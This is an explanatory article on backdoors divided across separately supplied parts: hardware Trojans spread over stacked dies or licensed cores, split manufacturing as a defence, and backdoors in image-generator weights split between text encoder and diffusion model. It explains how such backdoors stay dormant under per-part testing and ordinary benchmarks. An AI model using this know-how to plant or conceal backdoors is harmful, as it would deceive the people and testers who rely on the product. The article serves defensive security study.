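# Backdoors divided among separately supplied parts, in computer chips and in AI models

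## How chips and image generators are assembled from parts made by others

A divided backdoor is a hidden malicious function whose pieces sit in two or more components of one product. It works only when all the altered components are present, so replacing any one of them with a clean copy disables it. Researchers first studied the idea in computer chips, with malicious circuits spread over several pieces of silicon. More recently, researchers have shown something similar in AI image generators, with one half in the component that processes the text and the other in the component that produces the picture. Both rely on the fact that hardly any company that sells a chip or an image generator has made all of it.

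### From design to packaged chip

Most companies that design chips own no factory and instead pay a foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the US standards agency NIST, divides a chip's life into eight stages, the first five of which produce a finished, working part. First, customers and planners decide what the chip is for. Designers then work out the circuit, partly with other firms' software. Next, integrators join that circuit to blocks licensed from outside, because buying a tested block is easier than designing a new one. The fourth stage, manufacturing, includes both fabrication and packaging. In the fifth, testers check that each chip does what the specification lists.

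The bought-in part can also be a physical object, such as a die, which is a single piece of processed silicon. One package can hold several dies, and they can come from different suppliers. Engineers either stack the dies, which are then called tiers, or set them side by side, in which case they are called chiplets. Knechtel (2021), in *Hardware Security for and beyond CMOS Technology*, compares the stacks to skyscrapers and the side-by-side layouts to city clusters.

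Nobody along this route knows everything about the chip. The designer knows what each part of its own circuit is for, but often has to take a licensed block on trust because the vendor has good reason to keep its contents secret. The foundry normally receives the whole layout, with the geometry of every layer, but no explanation of what it all does. Split manufacturing, a defence that divides the work between two foundries, withholds part of the layout. A packaging firm handles finished dies and mainly needs to know which contacts to join. The tester has a list of inputs and expected outputs. The customer gets a working chip but, as Rekhi and colleagues note, can see very little of what is inside.

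### Trigger and payload

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuit. It usually has a trigger and a payload. The trigger is the condition that sets the Trojan off, or the circuit that detects that condition. The payload is what the Trojan then does.

Suppose a circuit adds two 32-bit numbers. It has 64 input wires, each carrying a 0 or a 1, so there are 2^64 possible inputs, about 18 billion billion. Someone inserts a few gates that hold an extra wire at 0 for every input except one. For that input, the wire goes to 1 and the last digit of the sum flips. The inserted gates are the trigger, and the wrong digit is the payload. A tester who tries a trillion random sums has roughly one chance in 18 million of hitting that input. Trying every input at a billion per second would take more than 580 years.

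*Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) similarly describes detection as depending on how rare the trigger is and whether the payload reaches an observable output. But a Trojan that is nearly undetectable from the outside may be fairly easy to find with the circuit diagram, because its gates are still there and a program can search for small clusters of gates that draw on suspiciously many signals and lead to an output.

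An even smaller example appears in *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* (2026). Two internal signals, T1 and T2, form the trigger, and the Trojan inverts a third signal, P, only when both of them are 1. In symbols, where ⊕ means "flip if the other value is 1" and ∧ means "and":

P′ = P ⊕ (T1 ∧ T2)

For the other three combinations of T1 and T2, P′ equals P and the chip behaves correctly. If each signal is 1 once in 10,000 clock cycles, and the two are independent, both are 1 once in 100 million cycles. The formula does not require T1 and T2 to be close together, or even on the same die. Other Trojans count events and act only after a long sequence of them.

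Specialists agree that the foundry is not the only supplier to worry about, but they disagree about who would be likely to insert a Trojan. Rekhi and colleagues hold that one can enter only before packaging, during design, integration or manufacturing. They rank the designer as the most dangerous, because someone who knows the circuit can pick a truly rare trigger, while a foundry has to squeeze extra hardware into a finished layout, where it is easier to find. Knechtel also doubts that the foundry would do it, but because discovery would ruin its business, which gives it a strong incentive to police its staff. He suspects bought-in blocks, dishonest designers and hacked design tools, and thinks a Trojan is arguably even more likely to enter during distribution and deployment, which the NIST paper excludes. These arguments are based on access and motive, and they don't establish how often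 anyone has inserted a Trojan.

### From prompt to picture

A text-to-image generator also consists of parts joined at an interface. The parts are neural networks, and a supplier delivers a file of weights, the numbers (often billions) that training has set. *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack* (Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes the arrangement in Stable Diffusion, an early open generator. Many current generators still use it.

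When an image generator receives the prompt "a red fox beside a fallen tree", a tokenizer cuts the words into pieces and replaces each piece with its number in a fixed dictionary. The text encoder turns those numbers into an embedding, a longer list of numbers that represents the meaning of the prompt. The diffusion model starts from random noise. At each step it takes in the current noisy picture, the step number and the embedding, and estimates which part of the picture is noise. The program removes some of that noise and runs the model again. The denoising happens on a compressed version of the picture, so a last component, the decoder half of an autoencoder, expands the result into pixels.

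The diffusion model receives only the embedding of the prompt, not the words themselves. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), a report on an open image generator, likens the encoder to a sensor because whatever the encoder discards is lost to every later component.

Some generators have more than one text encoder. Chen, Jeong and colleagues (2026) write in *Tuning Just Enough* that the first FLUX has two, Stable Diffusion 3 has three and HiDream-I1 has four. They add that developers usually treat text encoders as plug-and-play modules.

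### Why the parts come from different places

People build image generators from existing parts mainly to save money. Training a text-to-image model from scratch can take hundreds or thousands of GPU days, according to Huang and colleagues, so users start from an open model and adapt it. The makers of generators likewise use a finished language model as their text encoder. They usually leave its weights unchanged and train only their own diffusion model to work with its embeddings.

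A good language model also brings abilities that an image company would struggle to build. *SeFi-Image* (2026) uses Qwen3-VL, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that handles both text and images, because Qwen3-VL copes with long prompts, counting, spatial relations and both Chinese and English. The *Boogu-Image-0.1* team found that larger encoders gave better pictures, and chose the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL as a compromise between quality and running cost. However, when *i1* (2026) tested ready-made encoders with its own generator, Google's T5Gemma models did better than the two Qwen3-VL models. Such comparisons are possible because a generator's design is only loosely tied to any one encoder, although the diffusion model still has to learn the embeddings of the encoder it gets.

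The German company Black Forest Labs built its image generator FLUX.2 by coupling its own diffusion model to a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral, a French developer, according to its launch announcement, *FLUX.2* (2025). NVIDIA's *Speed Up Image Generation with FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) explains that Black Forest Labs' newer, smaller generator, FLUX 3 Image Klein, uses a Qwen encoder. Krea 2, from the American company Krea, takes both its encoder and its autoencoder from Alibaba, according to ComfyUI Wiki's *Krea 2 Open Source* (2026). Hugging Face's *Diffusers 0.39.0*, the release notes of a widely used software library for running such models, includes several more combinations.

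| Generator | Maker | Text encoder | Encoder's maker | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 dev | Black Forest Labs | Mistral-3, 24B | Mistral | Black Forest Labs |
| FLUX 3 Image Klein | Black Forest Labs | Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct | Alibaba | NVIDIA |
| Krea 2 | Krea | Qwen3-VL-4B | Alibaba | ComfyUI Wiki |
| DreamLite | ByteDance | Qwen3-VL | Alibaba | Hugging Face |
| PRX Pixel | Photoroom | Qwen3-VL | Alibaba | Hugging Face |
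| Anima | CircleStone Labs and Comfy Org | Qwen3 | Alibaba | Hugging Face |

Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) gives the model's size as 5.6 billion parameters, but that figure leaves out the text encoder, which adds about 4 billion. Roughly two fifths of the weights a user runs therefore come from another company. Five of the six generators in the table depend on a single family of encoders, so a problem in one widely copied Qwen file could reach several firms' products.

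Black Forest Labs says users may want to download the parts and run them locally because it lowers costs, lets them edit on a laptop, or suits organisations that have to keep their data on their own machines. The parts usually arrive as separate files. ComfyUI, for example, is a program for connecting such components, and ComfyUI Wiki's instructions for Krea 2 are to put the text encoder in one folder and the autoencoder in another.

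People swap individual components, which is easy because they are separate files. *Krea-2-Engineer V1 (4B)* is a text encoder retrained to produce better-composed pictures. Its publisher offers it as a drop-in replacement for the encoder in Krea 2, with every other component unchanged. To save memory, *The Weight Is Over* (2026) replaces the 4-billion-parameter encoder of FLUX.2 klein, a smaller FLUX.2 model, with a small translator and a language component already on the user's device, and recovers much of the original quality.

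Compression can put several parties between the maker and the user. A Hugging Face page titled *Qwen3-4B text encoder* offers compressed copies of the FLUX.2 klein encoder, the smallest of which is 3.38 GiB instead of 7.49 GiB. Its publisher made them from a file that Comfy-Org had repackaged from Alibaba's original model. Someone who downloads the smallest copy and joins it to Black Forest Labs' diffusion model is relying on four parties. The copy's weights differ from those of the original even if everyone involved was honest.

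At least one new generator is designed differently. NVIDIA released Nemotron-Labs-Image in November 2026, and according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *英伟达开放Nemotron-Labs-Image-30B-A3B权重，完整框架部分评测超GPT Image 2* (2026), it builds a picture token by token, much as a language model writes text, before a decoder turns the tokens into an image. A backdoor divided between a text encoder and a diffusion model has no direct counterpart in this design. But open generators commonly pair a borrowed encoder with a diffusion model built in-house, so the security of that pairing is a practical concern.

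### A backdoor in learned weights

A backdoor in an AI model is hidden behaviour that appears only when a certain condition is met. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences for diffusion models, describes a model that performs normally on clean inputs but produces what the attacker wants when the input contains the trigger. The hardware terms "trigger" and "payload" fit AI models fairly well. In an image generator, the trigger is typically something in the prompt. The payload might be a cat where the user asked for a dog, an unrequested style, or one fixed picture whatever else the prompt says.

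An attacker plants a backdoor in an AI model by changing its weights, usually through further training. The altered file can have the same size and layout as the clean one, so it may contain no added part comparable to the extra wire in a backdoored chip.

Image generators make many mistakes that nobody planned, such as miscounting objects, garbling lettering or drawing a hand with six fingers. These mistakes turn up in normal use, so a tester can estimate how often they occur by running a few thousand varied prompts. A backdoor's author, however, has worked to make it almost never activate on normal prompts. Chen and colleagues list this as one of the attacker's two goals, the other being that the trigger works. A clean model and a competently backdoored one should therefore both score well on ordinary prompts, so a good score does little to tell them apart.

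The method someone used to change the weights doesn't show why they did it, either. People often use personalisation for the harmless purpose of teaching a generator a new subject, such as their own dog, from a handful of pictures. Huang and colleagues showed that the same technique can plant a backdoor. Chip engineers face a milder version of this problem. Knechtel observes that it is not trivial to tell natural faults in a running chip from malicious ones.

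Testing one part at a time also requires someone to choose what the other parts will be during the test. A text encoder needs a diffusion model to produce a picture, and a die may need signals from its neighbours before it does anything useful. The tester would naturally use a clean or simulated partner. In the two-signal Trojan above, that choice could hold T2 at 0 throughout the test, and P would then be correct every time, whatever T1 did. Every supplier could honestly document a passed test, but those records might not show that the whole is safe.

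## Split manufacturing, a defence that hides the design from the foundry

Split manufacturing is a defence in which the company that owns a chip design divides production between two foundries. One makes the transistors and lower wiring, and the other adds the upper wiring, so the first foundry, which might be an attacker, never learns how the whole circuit fits together. A divided backdoor is also spread over separate suppliers, but it is the attacker who divides it.

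### Two stages in two factories

Foundries build chips from the bottom up. They form the transistors in the silicon, then add layers of metal wiring, numbered M1, M2 and so on. The lower layers are much finer. In a 45-nanometre process, the distance from one wire to the next is 130 nanometres in M1, 280 in M4 and 1,600 in the top two layers, according to *Is Split Manufacturing Secure?* (Rajendran, Sinanoglu and Karri, 2013). A fairly old factory can therefore finish a wafer that only an advanced one could have started. Split manufacturing depends on this difference, which has no direct counterpart in a file of model weights.

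The usual assumption is that the first foundry is untrusted and the second trusted, mainly because of cost. Rajendran and colleagues cite an estimate of $5 billion for owning an advanced foundry in 2015, which few design companies could afford. In what *A New Paradigm in Split Manufacturing* (2022) calls the classical threat model, the attacker works at the first foundry, has the complete layout of the lower part, and knows the design software and the standard gates. The attacker does not have the upper wiring or a working copy of the chip, because nobody has finished one yet and a customer such as a government agency would not hand one over.

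Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford proposed split manufacturing to the US defence research agency DARPA in about 2006, according to *A Survey on Split Manufacturing* (Perez and Pagliarini, 2020). IARPA, the equivalent agency for US intelligence, took up the idea in 2011 and made it well known with a programme called Trusted Integrated Chips. The call for proposals, reproduced in SAM Daily (2011), assigned the transistor layers to offshore foundries and the metal layers to trusted facilities in the United States. IARPA's *Trusted Integrated Chips* page lists seven main participants, including Carnegie Mellon, Stanford, Cornell, Northrop Grumman and Raytheon Vision Systems.

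The agency's problem was that commercial foundries, many of them abroad, made the best chips. *Trusted Integrated Chips (TIC)* (Polla, 2011), a slide presentation to prospective bidders, set the goal of near 100% assurance that nobody had added malicious circuitry. The offshore foundry would use 15 to 25 masks, the stencils that pattern a chip's layers, and the US facility would use one to eight. Polla planned to begin with a 130-nanometre process and reach 22 nanometres over about four years.

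### What the foundry is missing

A foundry with the whole layout can reconstruct the netlist, the full list of gates and their connections. It can then work out which signals are rare and where a few extra gates would have the intended effect. Without the upper wiring, the foundry has only groups of connected gates, with some connections missing.

To insert the two-signal Trojan P′ = P ⊕ (T1 ∧ T2), an attacker has to find three suitable wires in the layout. T1 and T2 should rarely be 1 together, and P should affect something the attacker cares about. How often a signal is 1 depends on all the gates that feed it, and how much P matters depends on where it leads. If some of those connections run through the upper layers, the attacker has to guess. A bad guess could produce a Trojan that fires all the time, which an ordinary test would catch, or one that never fires or flips a digit nobody uses.

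Knechtel claims only that the defence can hinder Trojan insertion "at least to some degree", because someone who does not fully understand the layout cannot easily insert certain targeted Trojans. A saboteur who only wants chips to wear out early needs to understand much less of the layout, and missing wires would do little to stop that. Polla had hoped for a stronger defence, in which any malicious circuit would be either detected or left without power.

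### Guessing the hidden wires

Suppose the split cuts 20 wires, leaving 20 loose outputs and 20 loose inputs. There are 20! ways to pair them, about 2.4 billion billion, and someone who pairs them at random will get one wire right on average. If the layout contained no clues to the correct pairing, the defence would be very strong.

But the positions of the gates in the lower part give clues to the wires in the upper part. Design software lays out the whole design before anyone splits it, and it puts gates that it will connect close to each other because short wires are faster and use less power. Rajendran and colleagues used this regularity on nine small test circuits and recovered 96% of the hidden connections on average. In the smallest circuit, which has six gates, they recovered all of them.

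They also proposed a defence, which swaps some of the connection points so that the nearest partner is often the wrong one. Their own attack still got 87% of the connections right. They argue that this percentage is a poor measure of the defence, because a few wrong wires can ruin a circuit, and they prefer to compare the outputs of the real circuit with those of the attacker's reconstruction. Ideally 50% of the output bits differ, since at 100% the attacker could invert every bit. Without the defence, less than 6% of the bits differed for most circuits, and with it the average was 42%. In one circuit the attacker connected 85% of the wires correctly and still got half of the output bits wrong.

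That is reassuring if the threat is someone copying the chip, but less so if the threat is a Trojan, because an attacker who wants to alter one spot does not need a working reconstruction of the rest of the design.

The test circuits were also tiny. Perez and Pagliarini compare these results with later ones from Magaña and colleagues (2016), Wang and colleagues (2018) and Zhang and colleagues (2018), some of which came from circuits with hundreds of thousands of gates. The table gives each group's best result for the circuit listed.

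| Attack | Gates in the circuit | Hidden connections recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Rajendran and colleagues | 6 | 100% |
| Rajendran and colleagues | 3,513 | 94% |
| Wang and colleagues | 3,513 | 93% |
| Wang and colleagues | 94,249 | 17% |
| Magaña and colleagues | about 847,000 | 5.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues | about 847,000 | 2.6% |

Size probably explains much of the fall, but the groups also used different methods and split their circuits at different layers. How the designer prepares the circuit also matters. When Wang's group repeated the 2013 attack on the 3,513-gate circuit, it recovered only 42% of the connections instead of 94%. Wang's group had given the design software the whole circuit undivided, whereas Rajendran's group had first partitioned it into blocks. *A New Paradigm in Split Manufacturing* notes that most industrial designs are undivided, so the 96% figure is a poor guide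 to how well the attack would work on a modern commercial chip.

The foundry can still learn something useful despite these low figures. One method that Magaña's group tried rarely picked the correct partner for a loose wire, but in 82% of cases it narrowed the search to an area that contained the correct partner. A Trojan attacker who cares about only a few wires might be able to investigate a shortlist by other means.

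Perez and Pagliarini also describe two attacks from 2019 that recovered a logically equivalent circuit in every test, including one on a circuit with 94,249 gates. These attacks need a working chip to check the guesses, which rules them out for a military chip that nobody can buy, but not necessarily for a consumer product. If a foundry makes the same product for several years, someone there could buy a chip from an early batch and tamper with a later batch.

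### An attacker who already has the netlist

The attacker described so far must first work out what the circuit is. *Securing Computer Hardware Using 3D Integrated Circuit (IC) Technology and Split Manufacturing* (Imeson, Emtenan and colleagues, 2013) assumes a stronger attacker, who already has the circuit's netlist and wants to insert a Trojan at a particular gate. The paper proposes moving selected wires onto a separate, trusted tier, so that the attacker cannot tell which physical gate corresponds to which entry in the netlist.

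They call their measure k-security. A circuit is k-secure if every gate in it is indistinguishable to the attacker from at least k − 1 others.

For example, a circuit might contain four identical AND gates, A, B, C and D, with A controlling whether a program can read protected memory. In the netlist, A and B each feed an inverter, while C and D each feed an OR gate. If the defender moves all the wires to the trusted tier, the foundry sees four unconnected AND gates, any of which could be A. If the wires to the inverters stay in the lower part, the foundry can rule out C and D, leaving A and B. If it could also see a wire from A's inverter to a kind of gate that B's inverter doesn't feed, it could identify A.

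The value of k for the whole circuit depends on its most recognisable gate. Even with every wire hidden, this circuit is only 2-secure, because it has two inverters and the foundry can tell an inverter from an AND gate. A design with only one gate of a particular type would have a k of 1 however many wires the defender hid.

An attacker who picks one of k candidates at random has a 1 in k chance of being right. Altering all k would certainly include the target, but it would also give an inspector more changes to find. The 1 in k figure assumes that the candidates are equally likely, but k-security only counts them. If A's position on the chip makes it a much better guess than B, C or D, an attacker's chance of being right is higher than 1 in k. Perez and Pagliarini point out that Imeson and colleagues did not test their modified circuits against an attack that uses gate positions.

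Perez and Pagliarini object on more basic grounds to assuming that the attacker has the netlist. They argue that someone who could steal it could probably steal the complete layout too, and that split manufacturing would then make little sense. This is surely right for design theft, since the attacker would already have the design. It seems too strong for Trojans, because an attacker could have the netlist without the final layout and would still need to find the right gate on the silicon, and k-security measures how difficult that is.

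The attacker can have little difficulty if the defender has only hidden the wires in the ordinary way. Perez and Pagliarini report that a hardware group studied this kind of attacker in 2017, led by a different Chen from the one behind *Tuning Just Enough*. Given the lower layout and the netlist, the attacker could insert Trojans even after the defender had swapped connection points as Rajendran's group recommended. The researchers measured roughly what share of the attacker's map from netlist to silicon was correct. On one small circuit, moving gates and wires around reduced that share from 90% to 25% but added 75% to the total wire length. In another test on the same circuit, the share fell from 78% to 10%, with four times the original wiring.

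### The price of hiding more

Splitting the chip at a lower layer hides more wires but makes the second stage harder to manufacture. If the first foundry stops after M1, the trusted factory has to produce all the other fine layers, and the defender loses much of the saving that justified using two factories. If the split comes after M6, an older factory can do the rest, but the first foundry has already completed most of the connections and can see them.

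k-security is particularly expensive. For a small test circuit called c432, Perez and Pagliarini give a k of 1 for the ordinary layout and 48 with every wire hidden. Reaching 48 took almost six times the original wire length. Sengupta, Patnaik and colleagues (2017), in *Rethinking Split Manufacturing*, put the added signal delay of the method at about 200%, which would make a chip roughly three times slower. A 2019 refinement by Li and colleagues, which Perez and Pagliarini also cover, adds dummy gates and wires as decoys. For the same circuit, a k of 25 still required 58% more area and almost 300% more wire.

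Sengupta and colleagues approached the problem from the other side and measured how much the layout gives away. For any two gates, let X be 1 if a wire joins them and 0 if not, and let D be the distance between them. The leak is the mutual information of the two:

I(X; D) = H(X) − H(X | D)

H(X) is the attacker's uncertainty about whether the gates are connected, and H(X | D) is the uncertainty that remains once the attacker knows the distance. If the distance is unrelated to whether they are connected, the two terms are equal and the leak is zero. As the researchers moved a growing share of the gates in the 3,513-gate circuit to random positions, the attack's success fell roughly in proportion to the leak.

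Moving every gate to a random position protects the circuit best, but it puts connected gates far apart, and the researchers found overheads of up to 600% in power, speed, area and wiring. They preferred to sort the gates into groups with few internal connections and keep each group in its own region. This reduced the attacker's success by an average factor of 5.3 for a split after M1, but only 1.7 for a split after M3.

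In *Concerted Wire Lifting*, Patnaik, Knechtel and colleagues (2018) tried to keep the cheaper, higher split. They selected the wires that would help an attacker most and routed them up into the trusted layers, with the loose ends far apart. In common test circuits, the attacker recovered none of the protected connections. According to Perez and Pagliarini, the method added 16.7% to the area and 9.3% to the power of the 3,513-gate circuit. For a defender worried about copying, that is a far better trade-off than random placement. The result holds only for the attacks the researchers ran, and a better attack might recover more.

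*A New Paradigm in Split Manufacturing* makes this criticism of nearly all the earlier defences and offers a mathematical proof instead. The designer adds gates that let the circuit work properly only if each receives the right fixed bit. These bits form a secret key and arrive through the upper wiring. The designer arranges the lower part so that it reveals nothing about their values. The proof concerns an attacker trying to infer the circuit. The paper acknowledges that a foundry could still tamper with the added gates, which would require separate checks.

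In a cheaper version, the first foundry makes the whole chip except for the key, and a trusted packaging plant connects the key's bits afterwards. According to the paper, a packaging plant can cost as little as $50 million, compared with more than $1 billion for a factory that can add upper wiring.

### Trial chips and present use

Several groups have made working chips this way. Perez and Pagliarini describe a 130-nanometre trial by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, with GlobalFoundries in Singapore as the untrusted foundry and IBM in Burlington as the trusted one. In measurements of ten chips, the split version of a small memory ran at the same clock speed as one made entirely in Singapore. It was also 25% smaller and used 12% less power, but only because the researchers had designed it differently. A second design, which converts digital values to analogue signals, performed the same to within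 measurement error. Across the early trials, Perez and Pagliarini report almost no faulty chips and a speed loss of about 5%.

Patnaik and colleagues mention a larger demonstration, a reconfigurable chip with 1.3 million transistors. In the most advanced trial that Knechtel describes, Samsung used a 28-nanometre process and divided the work between its sites in Austin and South Korea. This trial shows that the technique can work with much finer transistors than in the 130-nanometre trial. But because Samsung owned both sites, it provides less evidence about whether two rival companies would share the necessary details of their processes.

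The need for such cooperation was the main obstacle in 2020, when Perez and Pagliarini wrote that the ordinary supply chain did not include split manufacturing. The two factories' wires and vias, the vertical connections between layers, must fit together, and competing foundries seldom adapt to each other. Without mass production, nobody can measure how many good chips the method would yield at scale. Two years later, *A New Paradigm in Split Manufacturing* still reported doubts about practicality, yield and cost. The demonstrations show that engineers can join the two halves, but there is little sign that companies want to pay for the method.

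Bought-in circuit blocks also make a low split difficult. Perez and Pagliarini explain that a memory block typically occupies four or five metal layers, so a low split would cut through it. The chip designer may not have the block's full layout, because some vendors send only an outline and leave the foundry to fill in the rest. Few vendors have reason to redesign their blocks for a method that hardly anyone uses. A low split therefore suits the rare company that designs nearly everything itself.

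### What lies outside the protection

According to Knechtel and Patnaik (2019), split manufacturing protects a design against the first foundry, but generally not against the second foundry, the testing company or the eventual user, although some variants cover one or another of these. If the two foundries pool their layouts, they have the whole design. Split manufacturing also doesn't protect against a dishonest designer, or against a Trojan already present in a licensed block, because each foundry faithfully makes its share of the Trojan.

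The defence extends to some stacked chips. Imeson and colleagues used two tiers, and *A Modern Approach to IP Protection and Trojan Prevention* (Patnaik, Ashraf and colleagues, 2020) combines splitting with measures that disguise the vertical connections between stacked dies. In both cases, one company still owns a single design and decides what each manufacturer may know.

In many other stacks, every die is a complete product from its own supplier. *Hardware Security Threats and Potential Countermeasures in Emerging 3D ICs* proposes a separate protection for two commercial dies in a stack, which is to connect them through a small network instead of directly. In simulations, working out how the dies communicate took about five times as long with the network. But the network hides only the traffic between the dies. Each supplier knows its own circuit completely and could build one part of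 a Trojan into its die before delivery, however well the company that assembles the stack conceals the rest.

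## Hardware Trojans spread over several dies or suppliers

The parts of a divided Trojan can sit in different dies of a stack, or in a single die, in two circuit blocks that the die's designer licensed from outside. For stacks, *Comprehensive Analysis on Hardware Trojans in 3D ICs* (Zhang, Dofe and colleagues, 2020) reviews eight earlier papers and sorts the possibilities into four cases by where the trigger and the payload sit.

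### Four ways to divide a Trojan across a stack

The trigger can go in one die and the payload in another, next to the circuit under attack. In the researchers' example, a circuit in the top die gives off heat, and a temperature-sensitive part in the middle die then upsets the timing of a unit that checks passwords. Heat suits this purpose because the middle of a stack cools poorly.

Zhang's group built a bench version with a programmable chip, a microcontroller and a temperature sensor. The microcontroller took 6 minutes 52 seconds from the start of heating to enter its password-reset state, which normally only authorised users can reach. With a heat sink fitted to imitate a flat chip, it took 11 minutes 12 seconds. These times are a poor guide to real stacks because the heat had to cross open air. However, the experiment showed that the two parts can work together without a wire between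 them.

The trigger can instead stay beside the victim while the payload is in another die. In the example, a Trojan in the middle die's encryption circuit disguises the secret key and stores it in a rarely used memory in the top die, where an attacker can reach it more easily. The top die's memory passes its test, and testing the middle die doesn't reveal the key. However, the attacker may not need to alter the top die. If its memory is ordinary, replacing it with a clean copy would not stop the leak, and the Trojan would not be a divided backdoor in the sense used here.

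The researchers also tested a related Trojan that leaks the key through power consumption. In simulation, it changed the circuit's power use by less than 2.5%. On a programmable chip, a standard analysis of 6,000 power measurements recovered all 16 bytes of the key with the Trojan present and 14 bytes without it. An attacker could find the two missing bytes by trying at most 65,536 combinations, so the Trojan added little in this test.

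Two dies can also share the trigger. Each holds its own trigger circuit, and together they activate an attack on a third die. Zhang and colleagues stress that the trigger condition can then be much rarer, because the attacker has more signals to choose from. A Trojan in one large die could also use a very rare combination of signals, but when the trigger is divided, neither die contains the whole condition.

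Finally, the payload can extend over several dies. In a stack whose dies exchange packets of data, a rogue processor core in one die might issue a malicious packet, which a rogue switch in a second die delivers to a victim in a third. The rogue core and switch closely resemble normal ones and misbehave only when special packets arrive. Malicious hardware is also harder to disconnect when it sits in more than one place.

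The four cases are a working classification, and the boundaries between them are inexact. In a variant of the packet attack, the trigger and payload share a die and only the victims are elsewhere. *A Comprehensive Study on the Hardware Trojans in 3D ICs* (Zhang and Yu, 2019), an earlier poster, used the same packet attack to illustrate the shared trigger, and its fourth case was an information leak in a passive layer.

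Zhang and colleagues expect Trojans in stacked chips to be more likely to be spread over several dies than confined to one, because of cost and effectiveness. They reason that an attacker could go through poorly protected dies to reach a well-protected one. That may be true for an attacker who already has access to several dies, but any other attacker would have to infiltrate or persuade another company for each additional die.

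### Why a test of each die may show nothing

Chip makers usually test every die before stacking, so that they don't waste good dies by bonding them to a bad one. After stacking, according to Zhang's group, they test mainly for defects in the connections between dies and do not extensively examine the behaviour of the whole stack. The thorough testing therefore happens before the two halves of the Trojan are joined.

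In the two-signal Trojan from earlier, for example, die A might contain T1 and P while die B supplies T2. With T2 held at 0, die A gives the right answer for every input, so even an exhaustive test would not set off the Trojan. Such a test would eventually set off an undivided Trojan with a rare trigger. Die B, tested alone, can produce T2 but has no P to corrupt.

An inspector with the layout might still find the extra gates in either die.

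Stacking dies can also create the conditions that trigger a Trojan. *Securing the Interconnect in Heterogeneous 3DICs* (Halder and Ray, 2025) describes Trojans that respond to temperature changes or to signal patterns in the vertical connections, and so activate only in a complete, running device. By then the inner layers are hard to inspect without destroying the stack, and the debugging circuits may not reach all the dies.

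### The shared trigger on four programmable chips

Zhang and colleagues tested the shared trigger on two circuit boards. Each board carried two FPGAs, chips with reconfigurable circuits, and the four FPGAs represented four stacked dies. The first two sent image data to the third, which was meant to start a critical task only if the two images were highly correlated.

The researchers put a trigger circuit in each of the first two chips. When the Trojan was active, it let data through when the chips should have blocked it. An oscilloscope showed a flat line arriving at the third chip before activation, and part of the first chip's signal afterwards. If the Trojan kept control long enough to pass 100 dummy rows, the correlation between images that did not match could approach 0.9. The attack therefore changed the third chip's decision without altering that chip.

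This experiment is good evidence that altered circuits in two chips can jointly mislead a third, but weaker evidence about stealth. The researchers compared the output with the Trojan inactive and active, but did not report a run with only one of the two trigger circuits present. Such a run would have tested dormancy, meaning that a triggered input has no visible effect when only one altered component is present. They also did not report trying to find the Trojan by testing the chips one at a time. External wires joined the four chips, so the setup lacked the heat and electrical noise of a real chip stack.

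### A detection test in a simulated stack

The same paper includes a detection experiment using a 2011 method designed for flat chips. The tester puts a circuit through the same sequence of states twice and compares the current it draws each time. A clean circuit should draw nearly the same current in both runs. Some Trojans have an internal state that keeps changing, so the current differs between runs.

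Let D be the measured difference between the two traces. The researchers expressed their confidence that a Trojan was present as:

confidence = (D with Trojan − D without Trojan) / D without Trojan

A positive result counts as a detection. The simulations covered a flat chip and a stack, with one to eight copies of a small encryption circuit as the victim.

| Copies of the victim circuit | Confidence in the flat chip | Confidence in the stack |
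|---|---|---|
| 1 | +31.07% | −21.99% |
| 2 | +11.84% | +12.61% |
| 4 | +12.80% | −61.30% |
| 6 | +80.06% | −24.32% |
| 8 | +48.00% | −28.74% |

The method found the Trojan at all five sizes in the flat chip but at only one of five in the stack. When the researchers then varied the Trojan's size from 20 to 80 registers, the method missed it in the stack every time.

The Trojan in this experiment, however, was a circuit that leaks a key through power consumption, and in the stacked version the researchers put it in a different die from the circuit it attacks. It had no trigger shared between dies, so the results don't show how well the method would find a Trojan that has one.

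These values probably reflect electrical noise more than the Trojan, and the researchers had suspected that noise would cause trouble in a stack. A negative value means that the infected circuit repeated itself more closely than the clean one, which is hard to explain as an effect of the Trojan. The values also follow no clear trend as the victim grows. Even some of the detections are uncertain, since the researchers warn that noise or manufacturing variation could reverse a small positive result. A method designed for stacks might do much better.

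### Licensed blocks that work together

Within a single die, the threat comes from vendors of licensed circuit blocks. In *Designing Energy-Efficient MPSoC with Untrustworthy 3PIP Cores*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2020) consider chips with many processor cores, some bought as sealed designs. A dishonest vendor could spread a Trojan over several of its cores to make it harder to detect. One core would then activate the malicious circuit in another through a secret channel, for example by writing an illegal value to a particular memory location.

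The usual answer is vendor diversity, which means buying cores from several vendors and controlling which of them may work together. Rajendran, Sinanoglu and Karri, in *Building trustworthy systems using untrusted components*, describe the underlying principles as duplication, diversity and isolation. Sun's group uses two rules from earlier work by Liu and colleagues:

- Two cores from different vendors must run each task, and the chip compares their results. If the results differ, the chip raises an alarm and stops all later tasks.
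- If one task uses the output of another and they run on different cores, those cores must come from different vendors. The chip treats communication between two cores from the same vendor as illegal.

The first rule targets Trojans that produce wrong results. The second targets divided Trojans by leaving cores from the same vendor with no permitted way to communicate.

Suppose a car's braking chip has three tasks. It reads the wheel speed, uses the speed to estimate how far the car is skidding, and uses both figures to set the brake force. Each task runs twice, on separate cores, so the chip needs six cores. Three vendors, X, Y and Z, are enough:

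| Task | Needs results from | First copy | Second copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read wheel speed | – | X | Y |
| Estimate skid | Wheel speed | Y | Z |
| Set brake force | Wheel speed and skid | Z | X |

The two cores in every row come from different vendors, which satisfies the first rule. The three tasks in each copy exchange data, and their cores come from three different vendors, which satisfies the second. Vendor X supplies the core that reads the wheel speed in the first copy and the one that sets the brake force in the second, but these two cores exchange no data. If X has hidden half a Trojan in each, the halves cannot communicate without setting off the alarm.

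Under this arrangement, three tasks that all exchange data need three different vendors if each has its own core. Tasks may also share a core, which reduces the number of cores and sometimes the number of vendors. Sun and colleagues give an example with 11 tasks, or 22 after duplication, that needs five cores and three vendors.

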